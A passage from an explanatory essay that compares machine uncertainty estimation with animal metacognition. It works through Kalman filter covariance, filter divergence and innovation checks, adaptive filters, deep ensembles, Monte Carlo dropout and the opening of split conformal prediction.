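This method correctly identified all 4,100 test networks as visual or auditory, including those from the 21 datasets not used to train the autoencoders. The same labelling method, applied to the raw weights, called every network visual and so was right about half the time. The compression had therefore made it easy to find a difference that was hidden in the raw weights.

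Identifying the exact dataset was harder. The method chose the right one of 20 in 25.4% of cases, compared with 7.85% using the raw weights. Kanai and colleagues give chance as 10%, which assumes the guesser already knows whether a network is visual or auditory. A blind guess among all 20 would be right 5% of the time. The result is well above both figures, but most of the information seems to be about whether a network is visual or auditory.

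For metacognition, the main limitation is that a network's weights stay the same across inputs after training. The 16 numbers are identical for a sharp photograph and a blurred one, so they can't be used to tell whether a particular answer is likely to be right. Kanai and colleagues left out the networks' activity to isolate what the weights contribute, and they say that a fuller model should include both. As it stands, the proposal excludes the four estimators, whose numbers describe likely errors and not the process that led to an answer. It also leaves out the sense of doubt that makes a monkey decline a trial, which most research on metacognition set out to explain.

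The first-order networks also don't use the metarepresentation. The researchers computed it from outside the networks, so it resembles the "spylike" mechanism that Nelson and Narens excluded from their scheme. Kanai and colleagues note a related difficulty for brains, which is that one brain area has no direct access to the connections inside a distant one. They suggest that an area could learn about a process by receiving both its inputs and its outputs, but leave open whether any area does this.

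The triviality objection also applies to this proposal. A few small autoencoders meet its requirements, and few people would call them self-aware. Someone who thinks a Kalman filter is too simple for metacognition would probably say the same about a program that sorts networks into visual and auditory.

### Difficulty as an ingredient of self-knowledge

Langland-Hassan proposes that an animal's sense of difficulty is a component of full self-knowledge. He concedes most of the sceptics' case, accepting Perner's point that judging a trial difficult is a judgement about the trial, but he uses a theory of self-knowledge to explain why such judgements still matter.

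On this theory, which goes back to the philosopher Gareth Evans, people learn about their own beliefs by considering the world. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you think about the weather, not your mind, and if you conclude that it will rain, you can say that you believe it will. Alex Byrne has turned this into a rule, roughly that if something is the case, you should believe that you believe it. Following the rule requires only the ordinary senses and the ability to follow an inference, not an inner sense.

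The theory has a gap, however. If you have no opinion on whether it is raining in San Francisco, you can't learn that you have none from facts about the weather there. Langland-Hassan's rule, which is to conclude from a question's difficulty that you don't know the answer, fills this gap as long as people judge difficulty by their own attempt to answer. He argues that judging difficulty, unlike judging that a room is hot, is closely tied to seeing oneself as a thinker who might be wrong.

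This view requires less than the others, since the monkey's sense of difficulty need not contain a concept or represent a mental state. But a component may lack the important properties of the whole. Memory is also a component of self-knowledge, and nobody calls every act of remembering metacognitive. Langland-Hassan can answer that difficulty is more closely connected with ignorance than memory is, but his argument shows only that the experiments are relevant to metacognition, not that the monkeys have it.

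Proust rejects this account of self-knowledge, calling such inferences shallow and purely verbal. Langland-Hassan asks in reply whether self-awareness gets much deeper. Proust credits conceptual metacognition with new abilities, such as refraining from impulsive acts and rejecting what conflicts with one's values. Langland-Hassan thinks strong competing desires and changes in the evidence could explain these abilities without any thoughts about one's own mind, and he knows of no non-verbal experiment that tests specifically for the deeper capacity.

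An engineer could make a deep ensemble print "I don't know" whenever its members disagree. For Langland-Hassan, the disagreement might play the role of difficulty, but the printed words would express self-knowledge only if the system had the concept of not knowing. If he is right about how shallow self-awareness is, the ensemble differs from a person who gives the same answer mainly in lacking that concept.

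## How a Kalman filter computes its error covariance

The views of metacognition described so far mostly take the uncertainty signal as given. Whether that signal reflects how well an estimator is doing depends on how the estimator computes it. A standard Kalman filter computes its error covariance from settings an engineer chose in advance, without checking any of its estimates.

The filter Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 needs to store only its latest estimate and the error covariance between measurements. In the simplest case, the filter estimates a single quantity, such as the water level in a tank. The level drifts at random between readings, with variance Q. A gauge measures the level with a random error of variance R. The filter keeps an estimate x and an error variance P, which is the expected squared difference between x and the true level.

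### Predict and update

Each cycle starts with a prediction, before the gauge has reported anything. The level is as likely to have risen as fallen, so the estimate stays where it was. But the level may have moved, so the error variance grows by Q. A minus sign marks values from before the reading:

- x⁻ = x
- P⁻ = P + Q

Then a reading z arrives and the filter updates both numbers:

- K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)
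- x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻)
- P = (1 − K)P⁻

The difference z − x⁻ is the innovation. The gain K, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the innovation that the filter adds to its estimate.

The formula for K minimizes the expected squared error. If the estimate moves a fraction K of the way from the prediction to the reading, its error is (1 − K) times the prediction's error plus K times the gauge's error. These two errors are independent, so the new variance is (1 − K)²P⁻ + K²R. It is smallest when (1 − K)P⁻ = KR, which gives the formula for K. Substituting this K into the variance leaves (1 − K)P⁻. The filter therefore weights the prediction and the reading by their precision, just as sight and touch are weighted in the example of the line.

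In this example, levels are in centimetres, Q = 1, R = 4 and P starts at 4. The first estimate is 100 cm, and the gauge then reads 103, 100 and 102.

| Reading | P⁻ | Gain K | P after update | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 5.00 | 0.556 | 2.22 | 101.67 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 0.446 | 1.78 | 100.92 |
| 102 | 2.78 | 0.410 | 1.64 | 101.36 |
| Steady state | 2.56 | 0.390 | 1.56 | |

By about the sixth reading, P has almost stopped changing. In every later cycle, the drift adds 1 to the variance and the reading removes 1. A P of 1.56 corresponds to a typical error of 1.25 cm, compared with 2 cm for the gauge alone.

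P determines how far the next reading moves the estimate. An innovation of 3 cm moves it by 1.67 cm at the first step, when P⁻ is 5, but by only 1.17 cm at the steady state. The filter needs P to compute how much weight to give a measurement, though whether this counts as control is a separate question.

Most applications track several quantities at once. In Anderson and Moore's (1979) textbook, the filter for a moving vehicle estimates two position and two velocity coordinates, so P becomes a four-by-four matrix. Its diagonal contains the four variances, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of errors. If the filter has underestimated the vehicle's speed, it has probably underestimated how far the vehicle has gone, so a position measurement can correct the velocity estimate too. The steps are otherwise the same, with matrices in place of single numbers.

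### The readings do not affect P

The formulas for P⁻, K and P contain Q, R and the previous P, but not the measurement z. Gauge readings of 103, 40 and 900 would have produced absurd estimates but the same P column in the table, so an engineer could calculate that column before installing the gauge. Welch and Bishop (1995) note in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* that if Q and R are constant, P and K settle quickly and can be calculated in advance.

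P does depend on whether a reading arrives. If the gauge sends nothing, the filter can only predict, and P grows by 1 at each step. After ten missed readings, P has risen from 1.56 to 11.56, and the filter applies a gain of 0.76 to the next reading.

A gauge that breaks but keeps reporting is worse than one that goes silent. If the float jams and the gauge keeps reading 100 cm, the estimate soon settles at 100 and P at 1.56. After a hundred more readings, the true level has typically moved about 10 cm from where it was, but the filter still reports a typical error of 1.25 cm.

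Anderson and Moore prove that, if the model is right, P equals the filter's mean squared error over all the ways the noise might have turned out. If the noise is normally distributed, P is also the expected squared error given the particular readings received. Otherwise it may not be. For example, a gauge that is usually precise but occasionally wildly wrong can have the same variance as a consistently mediocre one. After a wild reading, the estimate is likely to be much worse than usual, but P is the same as it would have been after an accurate reading.

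Even in the basic theory, a filter cannot always calculate P in advance. Anderson and Moore use a filter to estimate the coefficients of an equation describing a plant such as a paper mill. The plant's earlier outputs appear in the measurement equation, so P cannot be calculated before those outputs exist. P then varies with how informative the outputs are, but the filter still does not compare its estimates with the true coefficients, and P is correct only if the model is.

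### Divergence

Engineers can usually find R by testing the sensor beforehand. Q is harder to find, according to Welch and Bishop, because engineers can't observe the process directly. Setting Q to zero is simpler, but it assumes that the quantity doesn't change at all.

With Q = 0 in the tank example, P after n readings is 4/(n + 1), and the estimate is the average of the starting guess and all the readings. If a small leak into the tank raises the level by a millimetre between readings, then after a hundred readings the level has risen 10 cm but the average has risen only 5 cm. The estimate is therefore 5 cm too low, while the filter's reported typical error is 0.2 cm. After a thousand readings the estimate is 50 cm too low and the reported error is about 0.06 cm. The readings keep rising with the level, but the gain is now so small that they barely change the estimate.

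This is divergence, in which the error grows while the reported uncertainty shrinks or stays small. Anderson and Moore warn that setting Q to zero can let tiny modelling errors grow into overwhelming ones that the covariance formula does not predict. They recommend giving Q a small positive value even when the quantity seems constant. With Q back at 1, the same leak leaves the estimate less than 0.2 cm behind.

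Some cases are harder to fix. A robot exploring an unmapped place must build a map and work out its own position on it at the same time. Since the late 1980s researchers had done this with an extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved relationships, such as those between angles and positions, with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2001) used the example of a stationary robot to show that this method is unsound in theory, contrary to what most of those researchers had assumed.

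Their simulated robot starts with a typical error of 0.7 m in each coordinate of its position and 5 degrees in its heading. It repeatedly measures the distance and direction of one beacon. These measurements only locate the beacon relative to the robot. They can't reveal which way the robot is facing, so the uncertainty about its heading should never change. In the simulation, that uncertainty started falling immediately. By the end, the heading variance was less than 6% of its initial value, which corresponds to a typical error of under 1.3 degrees.

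The approximations cause this. The filter recalculates them from its latest estimate, which shifts slightly with every noisy reading. The later approximations therefore don't quite match the one the filter used when it first put the beacon on the map, and the update equations treat the mismatch as information about the heading. Julier and Uhlmann prove that retuning the noise settings can't solve this, because if the heading estimate changes for one finite value of R, it changes for every finite value.

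For 3,000 steps, the errors of a moving robot with five beacons stayed within the bounds its filter reported. By step 5,000 the map had become inconsistent, meaning that the errors were larger than the covariance allowed. Julier and Uhlmann suspect that others missed the problem because most published runs lasted only a few hundred steps, and the few long ones used a compass, which slows the divergence.

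In an extended filter the covariance does depend on the readings, because the filter linearizes its model around the current estimate, which the readings shift. Here that dependence caused the false confidence, so a covariance that responds to data can still be a poor guide to accuracy.

### Checking the innovations

Engineers usually check whether the filter's prediction errors match the size its covariance implies. The innovation is the difference between a reading and the filter's prediction of it. Its variance should be S = P⁻ + R, because the estimate's error and the gauge's error both contribute to it. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) is the squared innovation divided by S. If the model is right and the noise is normal, the NIS averages 1 and is below 3.84 for 95% of readings.

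At steady state, S is 2.56 + 4 = 6.56. A reading 12 cm from the prediction scores 144 / 6.56, or about 22. If the model were correct, a miss at least that large would occur about three times in a million. Without the check, the filter would move its estimate 4.7 cm towards the reading and still report a P of 1.56.

The score doesn't distinguish a failed gauge from a real change, such as someone emptying a tanker into the tank. Many tracking filters discard any reading that scores above the limit. That is sensible for a faulty gauge, but if the level did jump by 12 cm, the following readings are also about 12 cm off and the filter discards those too. P and S each grow by 1 with every discarded reading, and it takes 31 rejections for S to grow enough to bring the score under 3.84. The filter then accepts the next reading with a gain of 0.89, which moves its estimate most of the way to the right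 level.

Discarding readings also biases later checks of the filter's uncertainty. A perfectly tuned filter exceeds the 95% limit on one reading in twenty, and if it discards those readings, the average NIS of the rest is about 0.76 instead of 1. An engineer who looks only at the accepted readings might conclude that the filter's uncertainty is too large. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) is about this effect.

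A single score is also noisy, so engineers average scores over a window of recent readings. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020), which proposes a "self-assessing" Kalman filter, describes such an average for use while the filter is running. For twenty readings from the tank, the average should fall between about 0.48 and 1.71 in 95% of windows. An average above that range suggests that the filter is overconfident. The lower limit matters too, because the jammed gauge repeats the same value, so its innovations and NIS are zero and a check for large scores alone would never detect the fault.

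A low average normally means that P or R is too large, so it could easily mislead an engineer about the tank filter with the jammed gauge, whose P is far too small. Detecting this requires a different statistic, the square of the actual error divided by P. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that this requires knowing the true state, so engineers can calculate it only in simulation or with a separate reference system.

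The two statistics can disagree. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a filter that tracks drones in a simulated mobile network. Its innovations were smaller than its covariance implied, and its true errors were larger. Raising R would have reduced the mismatch in the errors but worsened the one in the innovations, so no value of R could fix both. The paper attributes the mismatches to effects that the filter's two-dimensional model can't represent, and advises against using the filter's uncertainty to decide which measurements to accept or how to combine its estimates with others.

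### Filters that revise their own noise settings

An adaptive Kalman filter also uses its innovations to change Q and R. In the simplest version, engineers write the rule for changing them. Welch and Bishop give the example of tracking a person's head in a virtual environment, where the filter can use a small Q while the person moves slowly and a larger one when the movement starts to change rapidly.

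Other methods use the filter's errors. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) dates extensive research on these methods to the 1970s. One family, covariance matching, compares the observed variance of the innovations with the variance the filter predicts. If the squared innovations in the tank average 13 instead of the predicted 6.56, the system is noisier than the filter's settings assume.

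That comparison alone doesn't show whether to raise Q or R, but the order of the innovations can help. If the level drifts more than Q allows, the estimate lags behind and successive innovations tend to have the same sign. If the gauge is noisier than R allows, the estimate follows the noise and successive innovations tend to have opposite signs. With the right settings, the innovations are uncorrelated. *Physics constrained learning of stochastic characteristics* (2025) credits Mehra (1972) with early methods that estimate both variances from such correlations.

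*An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (Almuhaihi and Bernstein, 2026) applies the same principle to drift that is correlated over time, as when rain fills a tank for hours and then stops. The filter adds an unknown model of this pattern to its equations and adjusts that model until the correlations between innovations are as small as possible.

Some filters adjust R in response to a single surprising reading. *Online Inertia Tensor Identification for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft via Augmented UKF* (2026) describes a filter that observes another spacecraft, where glare or an obstruction can spoil a measurement. If the squared innovation is larger than expected, the filter adds the excess to R for that reading. Applied to the tank, this rule would raise R from 4 to roughly 140 for the reading 12 cm off, and the estimate would move by about 0.2 cm instead of 4.7 cm. P after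 the update would be about 2.5 instead of 1.56, so this P does depend on the reading. The rule assumes that the sensor is at fault, so if the tank really had gained 12 cm, it would delay the correction.

Adaptation can also fail in ways that a fixed filter cannot. Pezzella, Cimorelli and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Streamflow Models with Application to the Camastra Basin*, re-estimated both variances daily while tracking the water flowing into a reservoir in southern Italy. They prove that the rule they started from, taken from an earlier filter, makes Q grow without limit. In the tank example, this rule would estimate the drift variance at 2.56 instead of the true value of 1, because it counts the 1.56 of uncertainty left over from the previous step as new drift. The larger Q then produces a larger P, which inflates the next estimate of Q. Subtracting the leftover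 uncertainty solves the problem.

They also dropped a step that multiplied R by the NIS whenever the NIS was above 1 and never reduced R. Even a perfectly tuned filter has an NIS above 1 on about 32% of readings. In their experiments, this step raised R by several orders of magnitude within a few tens of days, which pushes the gain towards zero until the filter almost ignores its measurements.

Pezzella and colleagues ran the corrected filter on 37 years of daily data. No rainfall record matched the dates, so in one version they left the rain out and let Q account for it. Q rose from about 611 to a median of about 57,700, and the filter's average NIS was 0.978, close to the ideal value of 1. This average is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because the rule for updating Q pushes it towards 1. The filter was overconfident on the tenth of days with the highest flow, when the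 average NIS was 8.4 and the 95% range for the next reading contained it only 75.1% of the time. It was underconfident in the dry season, when the average NIS was 0.008 and the range always contained the reading. These opposite errors nearly cancelled out in the overall average.

Another version of the filter used artificial rain with realistic statistics but the wrong dates. Its estimates were less accurate than guessing the average flow every day, yet its 95% range contained the next reading 96.2% of the time. A filter can therefore measure its uncertainty reasonably well and still be useless as an estimator.

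The filter that Pezzella and colleagues corrected would handle the jammed gauge badly. Once the innovations are zero, each update lowers R and Q slightly, down to whatever minimum the engineer has set, and P falls with them. The longer the gauge stayed jammed, the less uncertainty the filter would report about the water level, even though nothing was measuring it.

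## How deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout measure disagreement

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout measure uncertainty by producing several answers to the same input and comparing them with each other, but not with the correct answer. The resulting figure can therefore differ between a sharp photograph and a blurred one. A standard Kalman filter, by contrast, can calculate its error covariance before taking any readings.

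### Several networks from different random starts

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. This gives a principled measure of uncertainty, but training such networks takes a lot of computation. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed a simpler alternative in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train one network design several times, five by default, on the same data. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order.

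The copies differ because a large network can fit its training data in many ways, and the starting weights influence which one training finds. Two copies that agree on every training example may still disagree on a new one.

Older kinds of ensemble often also give each member a different random sample of the data. If the sampling allows repeats, a sample as large as the dataset contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, so they train each network on all the data. The networks disagree only because they start from different random weights and see the data in different random orders.

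When the answer is a number, each network outputs a prediction and an estimate of the noise variance in the outcome. Suppose five networks estimate the water level in a tank from a photograph. They predict 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104 cm, each with a noise variance of 1. The ensemble's prediction is the average, 102 cm. Its variance is 3, the sum of the noise variance (1) and the variance among the five predictions (2). That corresponds to a typical error of about 1.7 cm.

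When the answer is a label, the ensemble averages the probabilities its members give to each label, which also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate was 22.2% for a single network, 19.1% for five networks and 18.7% for ten.

In a deep ensemble, a few lines of code outside the networks calculate the average and spread of their predictions. The networks never exchange information, so they could run on separate computers. None of them receives the spread, and calculating it does not change the averaged prediction.

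### Total entropy and its two parts

The usual measure of uncertainty about a label is entropy. If a network assigns probability p to one of two labels, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

An ensemble has two such figures. The code can average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of the result, which is the total entropy. Or it can take each member's entropy first and average those. The total is never smaller than the average, and the difference between them is the mutual information:

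total entropy = average member entropy + mutual information

Here are four ensembles, each with four members choosing between labels A and B.

| Probabilities the members give to A | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three ensembles all average to fifty-fifty, so a user who sees only the average can't tell them apart. The first is like a fair coin, which everyone agrees could land either way. The second is like a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nobody has looked at it.

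Mutual information is the amount you would learn, on average, about the label by finding out which member had chosen it. You would learn nothing in the first ensemble, because all its members give the same probabilities, but in the second you would learn the label itself.

Engineers usually treat the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) used such a split to find the examples from which a model would learn most. An input on which the members disagree two against two is a good candidate for human labeling, since the label will show which pair is wrong. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the split is also standard for deciding when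 a system should abstain and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement slightly differently. They measure how far each member's probabilities are from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and add up the results. The sum equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of members, so the second ensemble in the table would score 4 bits instead of 1. Scores on this scale are comparable only between ensembles of the same size.

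### One network with random parts switched off

Training an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) applies the same entropy formula to that network's repeated predictions as to the predictions of an ensemble's members.

Dropout was introduced to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that generalise. For each training example, a random selection of units outputs zero, so the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave it on and run the same input through the network several times, each time with a new random set of units switched off. The average of the outputs is the prediction.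 The variance among them is the uncertainty that comes from the model, and a constant is added to it for noise in the data. The network itself doesn't change, so the method works on any network already trained with dropout.

Gal and Ghahramani also gave a reason to treat this spread as uncertainty. A Bayesian starts with a range of possible weights and uses the data to update how probable each one is. The resulting posterior distribution describes which weights are still plausible, and the spread of their predictions shows how much uncertainty remains. For a large network, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so researchers look for the closest match within a simpler family of distributions.

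Gal and Ghahramani approximate the posterior of a deep Gaussian process with a family of distributions in which the weights leaving each unit are either at their learned values or all zero, as they are under a dropout mask. They show that ordinary dropout training, combined with a penalty on large weights, finds a close match to that posterior. Each pass with a random mask then uses weights drawn from the approximate posterior.

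Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far from the data, a network with dropout turned off confidently predicted a senseless value. With dropout left on, the prediction was still senseless, but the spread of predictions was large enough to warn the user. The spread also depends on the network's design. Gal and Ghahramani plotted bands of two standard deviations on each side of the prediction, but used eight for a network with a different activation function.

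### Osband's objection

The machine-learning researcher Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so that its output without dropout is 2x. With a dropout rate of one half, the network drops the input on half the passes and doubles it on the others to keep the average output at 2x. The output is therefore either 0 or 4x, with a variance of 4x² regardless of the number of training examples. For an input of 3, the output is 0 or 12, and the variance is 36.

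More data can change the weight without reducing the spread. Suppose the true relationship is y = 4x, with no noise. During training, a network with weight w outputs 2wx on half the passes and 0 on the other half. The weight doesn't affect the zeros, so the best choice is the weight that makes 2wx equal to 4x, which is 2. The network arrives at this weight, with the same variance of 4x², whether it trains on ten examples or ten million. A Bayesian who knew that y was proportional to x and that there was no noise would be certain of the relationship after one example.

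Real networks have many more weights, which makes the spread smaller. If a hundred units each carried a hundredth of the weight, the variance would be 0.04x². But that reduction would come from adding units, without the network having learned anything more about the relationship.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general result. If every example in a dataset is repeated the same number of times, a network trained with dropout has the same distribution of outputs as if each had appeared once. They call the result somewhat contrived, but it applies to simple cases. Suppose 7 out of 10 patients recover after taking a drug, or 7,000 out of 10,000. Without further information about the patients, the second dataset is the first repeated a thousand times, so the dropout spread is the same for both, even though a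 doctor should be far more confident about the recovery rate in the second case.

In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, doubling the data should halve the penalty on large weights for a given level of noise. This may change the learned weights, but it doesn't change the dropout rate. The one-weight example has no penalty, and its spread still doesn't shrink with more data.

A better approach is to tune the dropout rate to the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data. If the rate isn't tuned, they find it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights. *Rate-In* (2024) also adjusts the rates while the network is in use, according to how much information dropout removes. The method settled on similar rates regardless of where it started, but the user still has to choose how much information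 the network may lose, which affects the rates.

*Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) showed that shallow dropout networks, however they are tuned, cannot be confident about two separate groups of examples while being less confident about inputs between them. For example, a network trained on electricity use from very cold and very hot days should be less sure about mild days, but a shallow dropout network can't express this.

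### Errors the members share

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the members make. The five networks that estimated the water level had an average prediction of 102 cm and a variance of 2. If the true level is 102 cm, the networks' squared errors average 2 and the ensemble's squared error is zero. If the true level is 110 cm, the networks' squared errors average 66 and the ensemble's is 64, but the variance is still 2.

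For any ensemble, the average squared error of the members equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance among their predictions. The variance therefore measures exactly how much averaging the predictions reduces the squared error, but it does not limit how wrong the average can be.

Members share errors because they have the same design and the same training data. If the scale painted on the tank is 8 cm off in every training photograph, all five networks learn the mistake and agree on it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that members with highly correlated predictions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. It also notes that nothing in an ensemble or in dropout explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. Engineers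 have to test whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks on handwritten digits and then showed it letters. Every answer was wrong, since the networks could only choose digits. They generally disagreed more about images that looked less like the training digits, and they agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

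A dropout network is even more limited in this respect, because all its passes use the same trained weights and the masks can vary its answers only around what that one network has learned.

### What disagreement measures in very large networks

Disagreement between ensemble members is a questionable sign of too little data when the networks have more adjustable weights than training examples, because such networks can memorise their training data. The common argument for treating it as a sign is that all the members would converge on the same answer with enough data. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied networks with more weights than examples using random-feature models, which are simplified networks in which only the last layer learns and the earlier layers keep their random starting values.

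"Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization" proves that the average of infinitely many random feature models, each with more parameters than training points, makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model trained on the same data. In one demonstration, the average of 10,000 models trained on the same six data points was visually indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model. A member's difference from the average is therefore its difference from a much larger model, and the paper concludes that an ensemble's variance measures how much its members' predictions would change if the models were bigger.

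Disagreement among predictions can be quite different from uncertainty about the answer. Sometimes a larger model would give the same answer as a small one because both make the same unjustified guess. The variance is then low even though the data provide little information about the input.

The one exception in the theory is when the random features follow a normal distribution. The variance at an input is then proportional to that of a Gaussian process, which researchers often treat as the gold standard for uncertainty. Even then, the scale depends on the size of the models. With N examples and D features, the variance contains the factor 1/(D − N − 1), so for six examples, going from 200 to 400 features cuts the variance by about half without any new data. When Dern and colleagues used features more like those of real networks, the pattern of variance across inputs differed from that of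 the Gaussian process.

The theorems do not cover networks whose earlier layers learn, but some experiments on such networks are consistent with them. Dern and colleagues trained ensembles of ordinary networks on 12,000 house-price records. Once the members were big enough, the ensembles' predictions came close to those of a single large network, though the pattern was less sharp than for random features. They also cite Abe and colleagues (2022), who compared ensembles, such as one of four image classifiers, with a single classifier four times as wide. The ensemble's variance correlated strongly with the expected improvement from a larger model.

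The members of a deep ensemble sometimes hardly disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks for data made of linked points, such as traffic sensors on connected roads. Independently trained copies converged to very similar functions and kept agreeing even where their errors grew. The paper calls this epistemic collapse. Earlier reports of such a collapse mostly involved very large networks or very large ensembles, but here it happened with standard designs.

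### Whether mutual information tracks epistemic uncertainty

Many researchers still treat mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of image classifiers, describes the mutual information across dropout passes as a clear indicator of epistemic uncertainty. This interpretation is open to doubt because of both the formula and the networks that supply its inputs.

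*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises Wimmer and colleagues' (2023) critique of the formula. They argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance. One way to represent complete ignorance is a very large ensemble whose members' probabilities for label A are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The mutual information of this ensemble is only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for the ensemble whose members are certain but split evenly between A and B.

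Another, less convincing complaint is that mutual information changes when every member's predicted probability shifts by the same amount. Two members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two that predict 0.75 and 0.95 have about 0.06 bits, although the gap is 0.2 both times. But if one weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain and another gives 25%, they disagree by a factor of five, which arguably matters more than a disagreement between 40% and 60%.

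The same paper cites Tomov and colleagues (2025), who found that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the outcomes are noisy.

The other doubts concern where the members come from. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, since it treats a network's weights as random. It would measure the uncertainty the data leave only if the members were a fair sample of the networks the data still allow, but an ordinary ensemble is a sample of the networks that a training procedure happens to produce. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes a related point about a method that converts an ensemble's predictions into a range of probabilities, which improves the uncertainty estimates but still relies on disagreement caused by random starting weights.

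*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows how far apart the two samples can be. Two coins illustrate the argument. Coin 1 is fair, and coin 2 lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal chances. Nobody has tossed coin 2, so all the data come from coin 1. The mutual information between coin 2's bias and its next toss is 0.53 bits, as in the third row of the table of ensembles. More tosses of coin 1 don't change this, because they give no information about coin 2.

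Young concludes that the field's usual measure contradicts the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. The contradiction exists only if "more data" means more of the same kind of data, since a few tosses of coin 2 would remove most of the uncertainty. Young anticipates this objection and replies that many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, which would be wasted effort here.

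In an ideal ensemble, half the members would predict a 90% chance of heads for coin 2 and half would predict 10%. Young trained groups of eight small networks on many simulated versions of such a problem. Coin 2 favoured heads in half of the simulations and tails in the other half, and the data didn't indicate which, so the best prediction for each network was 50%. As training continued, all the networks approached 50% and their disagreement nearly disappeared. The estimate of mutual information from their predictions therefore got worse with training, falling from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) while the true value stayed at 0.368.

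This experiment is more like training networks on many different problems than training a typical deep ensemble, which learns from one dataset. For the single-dataset case, Young analyses a linear model with more weights than examples. The training data determine some combinations of the weights and leave the rest at their random starting values. The ensemble's variance at an input is the squared scale of those starting values times a measure of how much of the input lies in directions the data don't cover. In tests with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula's median error was 1.9%.

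Young overstates the case in saying that epistemic uncertainty doesn't appear in this formula. The correct Bayesian variance contains the same term for uncovered directions, multiplied by the square of the weight scale that seemed plausible before seeing any data. So in this model the ensemble ranks inputs correctly from least to most uncertain, and only the size of its variance is arbitrary. If the starting weights are twice as large as they should be, the variance is four times too large. An engineer can correct this by choosing the right starting scale, just as the water-tank filter gives the right P only if someone has chosen the right Q and R.

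## How conformal prediction builds sets with guaranteed coverage

A conformal predictor bases its uncertainty on comparing a model's answers with the truth, unlike a standard Kalman filter or a deep ensemble. In *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2022) describe conformal predictors as procedures that "evaluate the reliability of their own predictions". The reliability they mean is an average over many predictions, although the description sounds a lot like metacognition.

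### The split procedure

The most common version is split conformal prediction. An engineer divides the data into a training part and a calibration part of n examples, chooses an acceptable error rate α, and then follows five steps:

1. Train any model on the training part.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly a possible answer fits the model's prediction. For a numerical answer, the simplest score is the distance between the two.
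3. Calculate the score of the correct answer for each calibration example.
4. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
5. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

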